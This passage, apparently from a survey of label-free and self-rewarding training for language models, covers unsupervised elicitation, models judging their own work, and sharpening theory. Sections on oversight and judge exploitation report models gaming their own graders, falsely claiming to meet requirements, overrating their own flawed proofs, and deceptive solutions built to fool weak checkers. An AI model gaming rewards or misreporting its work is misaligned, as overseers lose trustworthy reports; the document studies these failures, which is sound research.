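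The researchers then trained two assistants from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of its comparisons with the human-supervised one, as scored by the reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both were far weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

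Later results with a stronger model were less favourable. With 5,000 training pairs, a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet did worse on average when trained on ICM's labels than on human ones. The gap was clearest on two hard test sets, one of them in mathematics, where the model trained on human labels scored 66% and most of the others were close to chance. The researchers attribute this to ICM being able to draw only on abilities the model already has, whereas good human labels can add to them.

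### Coherent labels that track something else

In the four-item example, the chosen labels were correct because correctness was the most natural rule for the model. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not favor truth over any other way of dividing the questions into two groups, such as by whether they contain an even number of letters. For any such division, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, and the "No" version the reverse. Which division the probe learns in practice depends on what stands out in the activations.

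"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" used film reviews to confirm that contrast-consistent search (CCS) can find labels that are consistent with one another but answer the wrong question. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt, CCS often learned to detect which word was there, and its accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS learned her opinion. The paper predicted that later methods would also struggle to separate what a model knows from what it expects somebody else to think.

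Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as a remedy because it requires more than logical consistency. It excludes arbitrary divisions that the model cannot infer from examples, but it still favours whichever inferable rule is most natural to the model, as their own failure case shows. They built a set of paired poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model does not associate mentioning the sun with a poem's quality. This failure is harmless because a person can see at once that the labels are wrong, but it would be much harder to notice if the labels followed a rule that usually agrees with the truth.

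Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such cases with CCS, related probes and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute and feeds predictions back as examples. They did not test ICM itself. When the prompt mentioned that a professor favoured one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 points on GSM8K. Most lost less than 5 points to odd punctuation. On the question of whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, had proposed a way to remove distracting features from the activations, but it made no appreciable difference when the prompt mentioned the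 professor's preference.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) defend choosing labels for their consistency. They define coherence as the joint log-probability of all the answers under a pretrained model, which is closely related to ICM's first term. The most coherent set of answers is the one the model could describe in the fewest bits. They argue that most sets of false answers that agree with one another still score badly, because they conflict with what the model learned from its training text, but they leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth. Their argument works well for conspiracy theories that most of the text contradicts, but is weaker for mistakes that most people make, because the text supports those too.

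### Opinions in place of facts

For questions of opinion, what people commonly say can be the right answer. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to infer how groups, such as the citizens of a country, would answer survey questions, and gave the results to a chat model as examples. With these examples, the model predicted new answers on an international survey with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real answers. Examples that were equally accurate but less coherent led to accuracy about 8 points lower. A model therefore learns more from errors that fit a pattern than from scattered ones, so it would also learn effectively from a coherent but mistaken set of labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to moral judgements.

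ICM depended on the model's training data. It made a weak 7-billion-parameter model worse on three of four datasets, and it did badly on Nigeria, which Mahbub and colleagues attribute to sparse training data. Fixing four labels to the true survey answers on the questions where ICM was least certain raised accuracy for Nigeria by over 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random.

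### The case for using it in oversight

When people can no longer grade a system's work but a model can judge whether it is sound, overseers could use a method that extracts this judgement without labels to learn something they couldn't learn from their own ratings. The blog-post experiment is a small example, since the annotators' labels would have limited the model's performance.

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues comes closer to real oversight. They had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and wrong ones designed to convince. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to follow the arguments, rated the deceptive solutions as more likely when it saw them one at a time. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems raised each other's probability. Someone writing a false argument has to avoid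 facts that would expose it, so the argument may fit poorly with other work on the topic. However, GPT-5 was told to deceive, and a model trained against such a check might learn to write falsehoods that are consistent with one another.

The salience objection matters most in these cases. Suppose one set of labels follows the truth and another follows what a human expert would say. The two sets differ only on questions the expert gets wrong, and on those questions the expert cannot tell which set is better. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a method could fail silently, for instance when overseers use it to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice.

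Real monitoring data would add other difficulties because nearly all of it would be harmless. Canavan and colleagues tried to separate safe from malicious computer commands after training on unlabelled examples, at least 99% of which were safe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no method that relied on these examples scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter model. Combining easy labelled examples with unsupervised training helped in some tests, but not reliably.

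In Wen and colleagues' plan, people still write the principles, ICM labels which responses follow them, and people check that the model has interpreted the principles as intended. A few trusted labels can be enough for much of that checking, as they were for Nigeria, but those labels came from an existing survey of Nigerians. On questions beyond human ability, overseers would have to rely on labels for easier questions and hope that the model applies the same standard to the harder ones.

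## The model as judge of its own work

The methods described so far infer a model's judgement indirectly, from its probabilities or from how well its answers agree. A developer can also prompt the model to grade an answer with a number, read that number from its output and use it as the reward. This works for summaries, stories and proofs, which have no short final answer to vote on, and the prompt can spell out what a good answer should contain. The drawback is that the model has to detect mistakes using the same weights that produced them.

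### Self-Rewarding Language Models

The best-known version predates the methods of 2025. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that a reward model trained on human preferences can be no better than those preferences, and that it stops improving because developers freeze it before reinforcement learning starts. They used the language model itself as the judge and repeated these steps:

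1. A separate, fixed chat model writes new requests in the style of human-written ones.
2. The model being trained writes four replies to each request.
3. The same model grades each reply out of 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and briefly justifies the score. It does this three times per reply, and the average counts.
4. The replies with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, and DPO trains the model to prefer the better one.

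The researchers first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had a model grade replies that people had already ranked, and kept only the grades that reproduced the human order. They then ran two rounds of training on pairs of replies that the model had graded. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons won against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4.

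| Training so far | Agreement with human rankings (%) | Win rate (%) | Reply length, relative to the second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written replies | 65.1 | – | – |
| Plus grading examples | 78.7 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| Plus one self-graded round | 80.4 | 15.4 | 1.4 |
| Plus two self-graded rounds | 81.7 | 20.4 | 2.3 |

Most of the improvement in the judge's accuracy came from the human rankings, which added 13.6 points. The two rounds in which the model trained on its own grades added another 3.0. The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the replies, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that judges tend to rate longer replies higher. They also preferred the later versions of the model when they compared replies to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each one.

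The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-graded rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes poor results in mathematics as a general weakness of such methods, and proposes having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

The wording of the grading prompt mattered as much as the training. Before the model had seen any grading examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs with the prompt described above, but on only 26.6% with a prompt that presented the five scores as a multiple-choice list. The second figure is probably below 50% because tied scores counted as disagreement. People had to choose between the prompts, using human rankings.

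A later theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), gives guarantees for repeated training of this kind. But it defines the reward as the model's log-probability for its own answer, so its results apply better to confidence rewards than to written grades.

### Comparing answers instead of grading them

Models tend to give most answers similar grades. Yuan and colleagues had to discard some of their grading examples because so many had a score of 4 out of 5, and in other experiments with a ten-point scale, 10 was the most common score for every model. If all the answers in a group receive the same grade, GRPO gets no training signal from them. Asking the model which of two answers is better forces it to choose one.

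*SERL* (Ou, Zheng et al., 2026) built a reward from such choices. The model writes four answers to a request and compares each of the six possible pairs four times, swapping the order of the two answers in half of the comparisons. An answer's reward is the fraction of all 24 comparisons that it wins. If answer A always beats the other three, B always beats C and D, and C always beats D, the rewards are 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

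Two adjustments keep the model from winning by writing more. A comparison counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and each win is multiplied by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A winner that is 10% longer therefore counts as 0.91 of a win, and one that is 10% shorter counts as 1.11.

SERL also trains the judge. Each verdict earns 1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the four answers, −1 if it contradicts the ranking, and 0 if the two answers being compared tie. This is close to a majority-vote reward for verdicts and has the same weakness, since a judge that always favoured flattering answers would be perfectly consistent and earn the full reward. J-Zero does not train its judge on the judge's own verdicts.

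SERL raised Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.4% to 59.9% within a few dozen training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's in 63% of comparisons, and its stories did so in 61.5%. The full improvement required training the model both to answer and to judge. Without the reward for judging, the AlpacaEval score reached only 54.5%, and without the reward for answers it fell to 51.5%, below the untrained model's score.

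Ou and colleagues also ran the method of Yuan and colleagues on the same model, but left out the human-written replies and grading examples. It scored 51.3%, so self-grading gave no benefit without that human data. RLSC, the confidence reward that Li and colleagues had used to raise mathematics scores sharply, scored 52.1%. Ou and colleagues suggest that concentrating probability on a few answers conflicts with writing varied and creative ones.

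SERL uses no outside reward during training, but Qwen3-8B had already been instruction-tuned, so it did not learn to judge answers from scratch. The evaluations also relied on automated judges. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo judged the summaries similarly, but two models from one developer may well share preferences.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Self-judging assumes that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. This is reasonable to expect for tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. Solving a large sudoku, for example, can take a long search, while checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated digits.

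Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the assumption into something measurable, the generation–verification gap. In its simplest form, the model answers questions many times, judges its own answers and discards those it rejects:

gap = accuracy of the answers that remain − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Accepted right answers then make up 32% of all answers and accepted wrong ones 18%, so 64% of the accepted answers are correct. The gap between that and the model's original accuracy is 24 points. It would be zero if the judge accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate. A strict judge is therefore better than a lenient one only if it rejects a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

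A gap of 24 points is less impressive when there is more room to improve, so the researchers also divide the gap by the distance to a perfect score. In the example, this relative gap is 24 ÷ 60, or 40%. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a looser definition, in which the gap is positive whenever choosing one answer from several is more accurate than taking a single sample. By that definition, a majority vote also counts as verification.

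Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models, which gave 128 answers to each question and assessed each answer once. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen-2 on trivia questions and 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles.

| | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: accuracy (%) | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| Trivia: gap (points) | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku: accuracy (%) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Sudoku: gap (points) | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

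On trivia, the gap was close to zero at every size, because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it by rereading its answer. On sudoku, filtering helped only the largest models, nearly tripling the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model, to about 26%. The rules of sudoku are simple, but a model still has to be able to apply them to check an answer.

On mathematics, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute, at least for some ways of asking the model for a verdict. When one model judged another's work, the gap widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger writer, whose mistakes are harder to spot. A fixed judge therefore becomes less useful as the model it trains improves.

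Updating the judge along with the writer did not prevent this. When Qwen-1.5 models repeatedly trained on the GSM8K answers they had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Combining different checks helped somewhat. Keeping only answers that passed all three gave Qwen-2 72B a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 points for each check alone.

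### Self-verification on number puzzles

He and colleagues tested self-judging as a training reward on Countdown, a task whose answers are especially easy to check. The model has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 4, 7 and 25 and a target of 93, one solution is 25 × 4 − 7. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. After the model wrote an expression, they prompted it again to check that the expression used each number exactly once and equalled the target. They used its verdict, True or False, as the reward.

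Both models became much more accurate than they did with a confidence reward. Reward accuracy, the share of verdicts that matched the true result, dropped around step 200, which the researchers attribute to the policy exploiting its own verifier. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the share of correct expressions kept rising. As with majority votes, reward accuracy is weak evidence by itself, so the steady rise in correct expressions is a better sign that the verdicts were useful.

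Instruction training made a large difference. The instruct version of Qwen3-1.7B started above 60%, already better than the base version after training, and improved to over 80%. It also learned with either of two human-written verification prompts. The base version learned only with the more detailed one, which told the model not to solve the puzzle itself and to reject anything that was not a valid expression.

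He et al. classify this as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers, because it exploits the difference between producing an answer and checking one. A calculator could have checked every expression in the experiment and would have stayed reliable throughout. But the model's verdicts depend on its weights and the wording of the prompt, and they became less accurate for part of the training.

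The reward is therefore better described as self-generated, but it differs from a reward for confidence or agreement because the prompt contains rules that the model can apply to each expression. An answer that the model writes confidently every time can still fail the check. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have rules this exact.

### What anchors the judge in larger models

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used self-judging in Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from 2025. According to Moonshot's Kimi website, the model critiques its own answers on tasks that no automatic check can grade, such as writing a research report. It compares pairs of answers using rubrics, lists of criteria for a good response. Some rubrics cover general values for an assistant, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request.

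Two kinds of outside data support the critic's judgements. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic using the model's attempts at tasks with verifiable answers. Moonshot reasons that a critic that gets better at judging checkable work will also get better at judging other work. That is plausible for factual accuracy and sound reasoning, but correct mathematical answers give the critic little information about whether a story is good.

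Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, tie a model's self-assessment to an answer key more directly. When the model finishes a solution, their method reads the probability it gives to one particular unused token coming next, and converts it into a score:

score = β × (log-probability of the token − a constant)

The constant is the token's average log-probability before training. Alongside ordinary RLVR, the model learns to bring this score close to 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. For example, if β is 0.1 and the constant is −23, a score of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 2 in a million, and a score of 0 to about 1 in 10 billion. The model almost never writes the token in either case, so the score does not affect its normal output. Computing the score takes at most one extra token, and it can be used to rank answers later, when no answer key is available. It can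 also be a small part of the reward during training, but it is still trained to match the answer key.

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language have no answer key, so DeepSeek relied on experts to grade them. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians score a sample of model-written proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

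A verifier could earn this reward by predicting the right score, even if it invented the faults it reported. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms too, and used these grades to train a meta-verifier that checks whether the reported faults exist. After they added the meta-verifier's assessment to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

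The verifier then trained a proof-writing model. When prompted to write a proof and assess it in the same response, this model tended to declare its proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues responded by making the self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-analysis

The table shows the reward when the self-analysis receives full marks for quality.

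| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always earns a higher reward than hiding it, and correcting the flaw earns even more. A model that could choose its own score would have no such incentive, but here the verifier's score determines whether the self-assessment was accurate.

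As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder for people to find, so DeepSeek automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every fault it reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that found faults, and a score of 1 if it confirmed none. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. By then, the verifier and the proof writer were successive versions of the same model. If both the verifier and the meta-verifier missed an error, the procedure would label the flawed proof correct and train the next verifier to miss the error too.

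Human experts, rather than the model itself, graded the final proofs. They found that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students in which the best human score was 90. Before submitting an answer, the system worked on a pool of 64 candidate proofs per problem and checked each proof 64 times.

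The developers of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish full training recipes. Anthropic described one related method in 2022, Constitutional AI, in which a language model judged responses according to written principles. As Yuan and colleagues point out, Anthropic used those judgements to train a separate reward model, which stayed fixed during the assistant's training. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the reward for current closed models comes from the models' own judgements, or which human data keep those judgements accurate.

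### How models exploit their own judges

A judge's occasional mistakes matter more in training than in testing, because training makes the answers that cause them more common. Suppose a judge accepts half of a model's ordinary answers but 90% of those that end by claiming that they meet every requirement. Even if only one answer in a hundred ends this way at first, those answers earn above-average rewards whether or not the claim is true. The model therefore learns to make the claim more often, which raises its average reward just as real improvement would.

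Experiments without SERL's safeguards give an idea of how quickly this can happen. When Ou and colleagues removed the length rule, the average summary grew to more than 1,000 tokens within a few training iterations, compared with about 600 with the rule. When they stopped swapping the order of the answers, the judge began to prefer whichever answer came second, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 59.9% to 54.0%. Swapping works because a judge that always picked the second answer would then give every answer the same number of wins. It does not protect against a preference for something in the answers themselves, such as a confident tone.

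Similar problems appear without training. Song and colleagues had models choose among their own answers in knockout tournaments, and found that each round generally improved accuracy by less than the one before. The answers that survive to the later rounds include the wrong ones that the judge is most likely to pick. Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of selection over hundreds of updates, and the model can also learn to write more of these wrong answers.

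Rubrics make a judge's criteria explicit, but they can be incomplete. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends basing them on the knowledge of human experts, listing common errors as well as merits, and giving factual accuracy more weight than style. Model-written rubrics often fall short of this. In *C2* (2026), annotators found that 17 of 80 rubrics written by Qwen3-8B left out an important requirement of the task. After the model was trained to write rubrics, 8 of 80 did. The annotators checked only the rubrics, not a model trained on them, but a model rewarded under an incomplete rubric would lose no reward by ignoring the missing requirement.

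In training Kimi K2, Moonshot used rubrics against reward hacking and an extra check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. When code could test an instruction, such as a limit on length, Moonshot used code instead of a judge.

Replacing the model's verdict with an outside measure does not always improve the results. Ou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to maximise the overlap between its summaries and human-written reference summaries, as measured by ROUGE-L, a standard automatic score. Its summaries were about a fifth as long as SERL's and lost 99% of comparisons with them, which the researchers attributed to poor reference summaries or reward hacking. Counting the words a summary shares with a reference is a much cruder test of quality than the model's own judgement.

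## What such rewards can teach: sharpening what the model already prefers

A reward for confidence or agreement, unlike a written verdict, depends only on the model's own probabilities. For a single question, we can therefore calculate the outcome of training on such a reward without using the correct answer.

### Where a majority-vote reward leads

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

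J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here y runs over all possible answers to a question, r(y) is an answer's reward, and π_ref is the reference model. To find the maximum, multiply each reference probability by e^(r(y)/β) and divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1. Call this new distribution π*. The objective can then be rewritten as

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

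With a majority-vote reward, if the majority answer has a total probability of p before the update, its probability under π* is

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). The table shows the effect of three such updates on one question, with β = 1 and the latest model as the new reference each time.

| Full updates | Majority answer (%) | Second answer (%) | All other answers (%) |
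|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 64 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 83 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 93 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right, but falls from 30% to 3.5% if the second answer is right.

If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the probability of the majority answer would stay at 64%. But β is much smaller in practice, so even the first optimum puts almost all of the probability on the majority answer.

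### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove a theorem that extends this calculation to repeated training. They assume that the majority answer stays the same throughout and that every update raises its probability. Its probability then converges to 1, and the probability of all other answers shrinks by a roughly constant factor per update. Solutions that reach the majority answer keep their initial relative probabilities.

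The second assumption is slightly too weak, because a probability can keep rising in ever smaller steps and level off at, for example, 70%. The proof therefore also requires each update to cover at least a fraction η of the distance to the optimum. Late in training, each update multiplies the remaining probability by at most about 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). With β = 1, this bound is 0.37 for full updates (η = 1) and 0.94 for updates a tenth as large (η = 0.1).

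To check the assumptions, the researchers trained a model on each of four MATH500 problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer to each problem never changed, and its probability rose from 7–15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

Ordinary training uses far fewer samples, often eight, so a close runner-up can win some of the early votes. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves convergence to the initially most likely output without assuming a stable majority, but it does so by replacing each sampled reward with its average, which removes the luck. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how much luck matters. For two leading answers that start close together, in the simplest case where each answer has its own adjustable score, they prove that for small steps

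chance that the runner-up wins ≈ 1 − Φ(initial gap ÷ (σ√η))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the difference between the two answers' scores, and σ measures the noise in the votes. η is now the effective step size. In one simulated example with eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By the formula, quartering the step size would have cut that to about 15%.

In a real network the answers share parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of the weaker answers can also lower that of a leading one. Hwang and colleagues measured this coupling before training three models on multiple-choice questions, and their predictions of the winning answers were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. In the runs continued for 300 steps, an answer reached 95% in 1,792 cases and never lost its lead afterwards. The first assumption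 of the theorem can therefore fail early in training, but the model still converges on one of its initial favourites, regardless of which answer is correct.

### How confidence rewards fit

For a reward equal to the logarithm of an answer's probability, the same closed form raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 1, this squares each probability before rescaling. Three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would move to 66%, 24% and 11% after one full update, and to 87%, 11% and 2% after a second.

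He and colleagues write most intrinsic rewards as a cross-entropy between the model's distribution and some reference distribution. They argue that most of these rewards are higher for the more probable of two answers. Each update then widens the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, which preserves or increases the difference in reward. This part of the paper is a proof sketch, and this pattern does not hold for every confidence reward. An improbable answer can still have high self-certainty, which the researchers say needs a separate analysis. Token entropy does not depend on which token the model picked.

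The rewards can also favour different answers to the same question. Suppose a model has one stock solution ending in 15, with a probability of 5%, and a hundred solutions ending in 12, with a probability of 0.5% each. Majority voting trains the model towards 12, which has a total probability of 50%, while a reward for the probability of the whole text trains it towards 15.

### Sharpening as a shortcut for search

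Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) had already formally defined sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They call a model sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it puts most of its probability on the response with the highest self-reward. In their main analysis, the self-reward is the log-probability that the original model gives to the whole response, and it stays fixed during training.

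Their theory explains why this could help. A model can easily compute the probability of a response it is shown, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient general method is known. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, can miss it. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. A has two equally likely continuations, while B has one with a probability of 90%. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a response with a probability of 30%, but the most likely response starts with B and has a probability of 36%. Training can make such a response easy to produce, so users do not have to search for it later.

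The number of samples a method needs depends on how rarely the model writes its best response. If that response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a method that learns from ordinary samples needs roughly 1,000 of them for it to appear once. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind, and show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid it when the family of models has a simple enough structure. The exploration result is for stylised models, and the methods of 2025 mostly rely on ordinary sampling.

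The researchers also tested whether a model's most likely responses are better ones. They drew up to 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one. This beat a single random sample for every model and task they tried, but it did not always beat greedy decoding. Drawing more samples sometimes made the results worse, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be useful or because the most likely answers were short and skipped the reasoning. When they trained Phi-3.5-Mini on its own most likely answers, its accuracy rose by 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K, relative to greedy decoding before training.

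### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues looked for sharpening in individual problems by training a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 random MATH500 problems for 100 epochs. The reward was the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. The greedy answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident, but its greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong.

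Two of the three changes corrected a greedy answer that was wrong at first. In both, the sample with the highest reward was usually right. This fits Huang and colleagues' account, in which a model can give its highest score to a response that greedy decoding misses. In the third case, the model went from a correct answer to a wrong one, and the highest-scoring sample alternated between right and wrong.

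The next experiment seems to contradict this. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and again trained a separate copy of the model on each. Training reinforced the errors on those problems, but the greedy answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right.

The choice of test problems explains part of this result. They were the same two on which direct training had corrected the model's answers, so the researchers already knew that its most confident samples on them tended to be right. If training on any problem makes a model more decisive overall, these problems in particular should benefit. The experiment shows that sharpening can spread from one problem to another, but two favourable cases do not show how often it helps.

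A larger test supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues selected 32 competition problems on which the majority answer was wrong and had over 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of training, the majority answers were all still wrong, but scores on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. Almost none of the labels were correct, so the improvement must have come from something else that the training changed.

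### Why wrong labels need not spoil a batch

The theorem treats each question as if it had its own model, but every update changes weights that all questions share. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured how much training on one question changes the model's output for others. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the model in the single-problem experiments, a small training step on a question changed the output for that question less than twice as much as a step on a different question did. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the output for that question.

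Wrong labels therefore do little harm unless they push the model in a common direction. A hundred equal steps in one direction end 100 steps from the start, but a hundred in unrelated directions typically end only about 10 steps away. Wilson and colleagues found that updates from true answers had a clear common direction, while the errors that majority voting introduced were about as unrelated to one another as random rewards. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the batch update from majority votes still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them.

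They also deliberately reversed some of the true labels. Reversing up to 30% at random left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers ruined it. A misconception that affects many questions would behave like these rule-based errors, and a larger batch would not remove it.

This cancellation cannot explain the single-problem runs, because their batches contained no other questions. In those runs, the strong influence between questions can explain why training on one question affects others, but not why the effect was good.

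The shared weights explain how training can change a majority answer. Zuo and colleagues' method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-answer vote on MATH500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, which could not have happened if the answers to every question had converged on the initial majority. Zuo and colleagues also found that a trained model's single answers could beat the untrained model's vote. In tests by He and colleagues, this held even when the vote covered 1,024 answers, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the vote's lower accuracy, although unfinished answers could still have reduced it.

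In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, by contrast, training on the test questions improved only a little on the original model's majority vote over 32 answers. Labels the original model produced once, before training, worked about as well as labels updated during training. Wilson and colleagues also found that training with true answers made majority votes on new questions more accurate, while majority-vote training mainly made single answers more reliable.

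### Whether a model can learn anything new from itself

One argument that a model cannot gain new information from its own rewards relies on the data-processing inequality. If Y is computed from X, with or without random numbers, Y cannot contain more information than X about anything else. Let X be the original model together with its training questions, and Y the model after training on its own rewards. If neither the original weights nor the questions contain any trace of a telephone number, for example, the model cannot learn the number by voting on its own answers.

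The inequality takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people would have to do some work to find them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the original but is usable only after decryption. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly argues for measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing time, and by that measure a fixed calculation can greatly increase it. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical of self-improvement, accepts that more computation can bring out consequences implicit in fixed data. The disagreement is therefore about how much a model can extract through more computation,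 and Huang and colleagues accordingly describe self-improvement as a computational phenomenon.

Pass@k is a partial test for sharpening. A fully sharpened model gives the same answer to a problem every time, so its pass@k equals its pass@1. For example, a model might attempt 100 problems. On 60, its majority answer is right, and it gives that answer 50% of the time. On 30, its majority answer is wrong, and it gives the right answer 5% of the time. On the last 10, it is never right. Complete sharpening would raise pass@1 from 31.5% to 60% and lower pass@64 from about 89% to 60%.

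Even training with external checks often shows a mild version of this pattern. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that such training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the trained model solved 66.8% of problems within 256 attempts and the base model solved 68.3%, a difference too small to be sure of. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) found that training did not significantly widen the range of hard problems a small model could solve. For rewards without labels, *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that majority voting steadily reduced the number of different answers per question, while a softer reward kept that number close to its level in training with true answers.

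These results make it unlikely that the usual methods add many new solutions, but they don't rule it out. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* points out that a limited number of attempts does not reveal everything a model can generate. A high pass@k also does not mean the model could have given a user the answer, because if a correct solution appears once in 200 attempts, somebody still has to recognise it. A model that learns to produce that solution on the first attempt is more useful, even though it could already generate the solution before.

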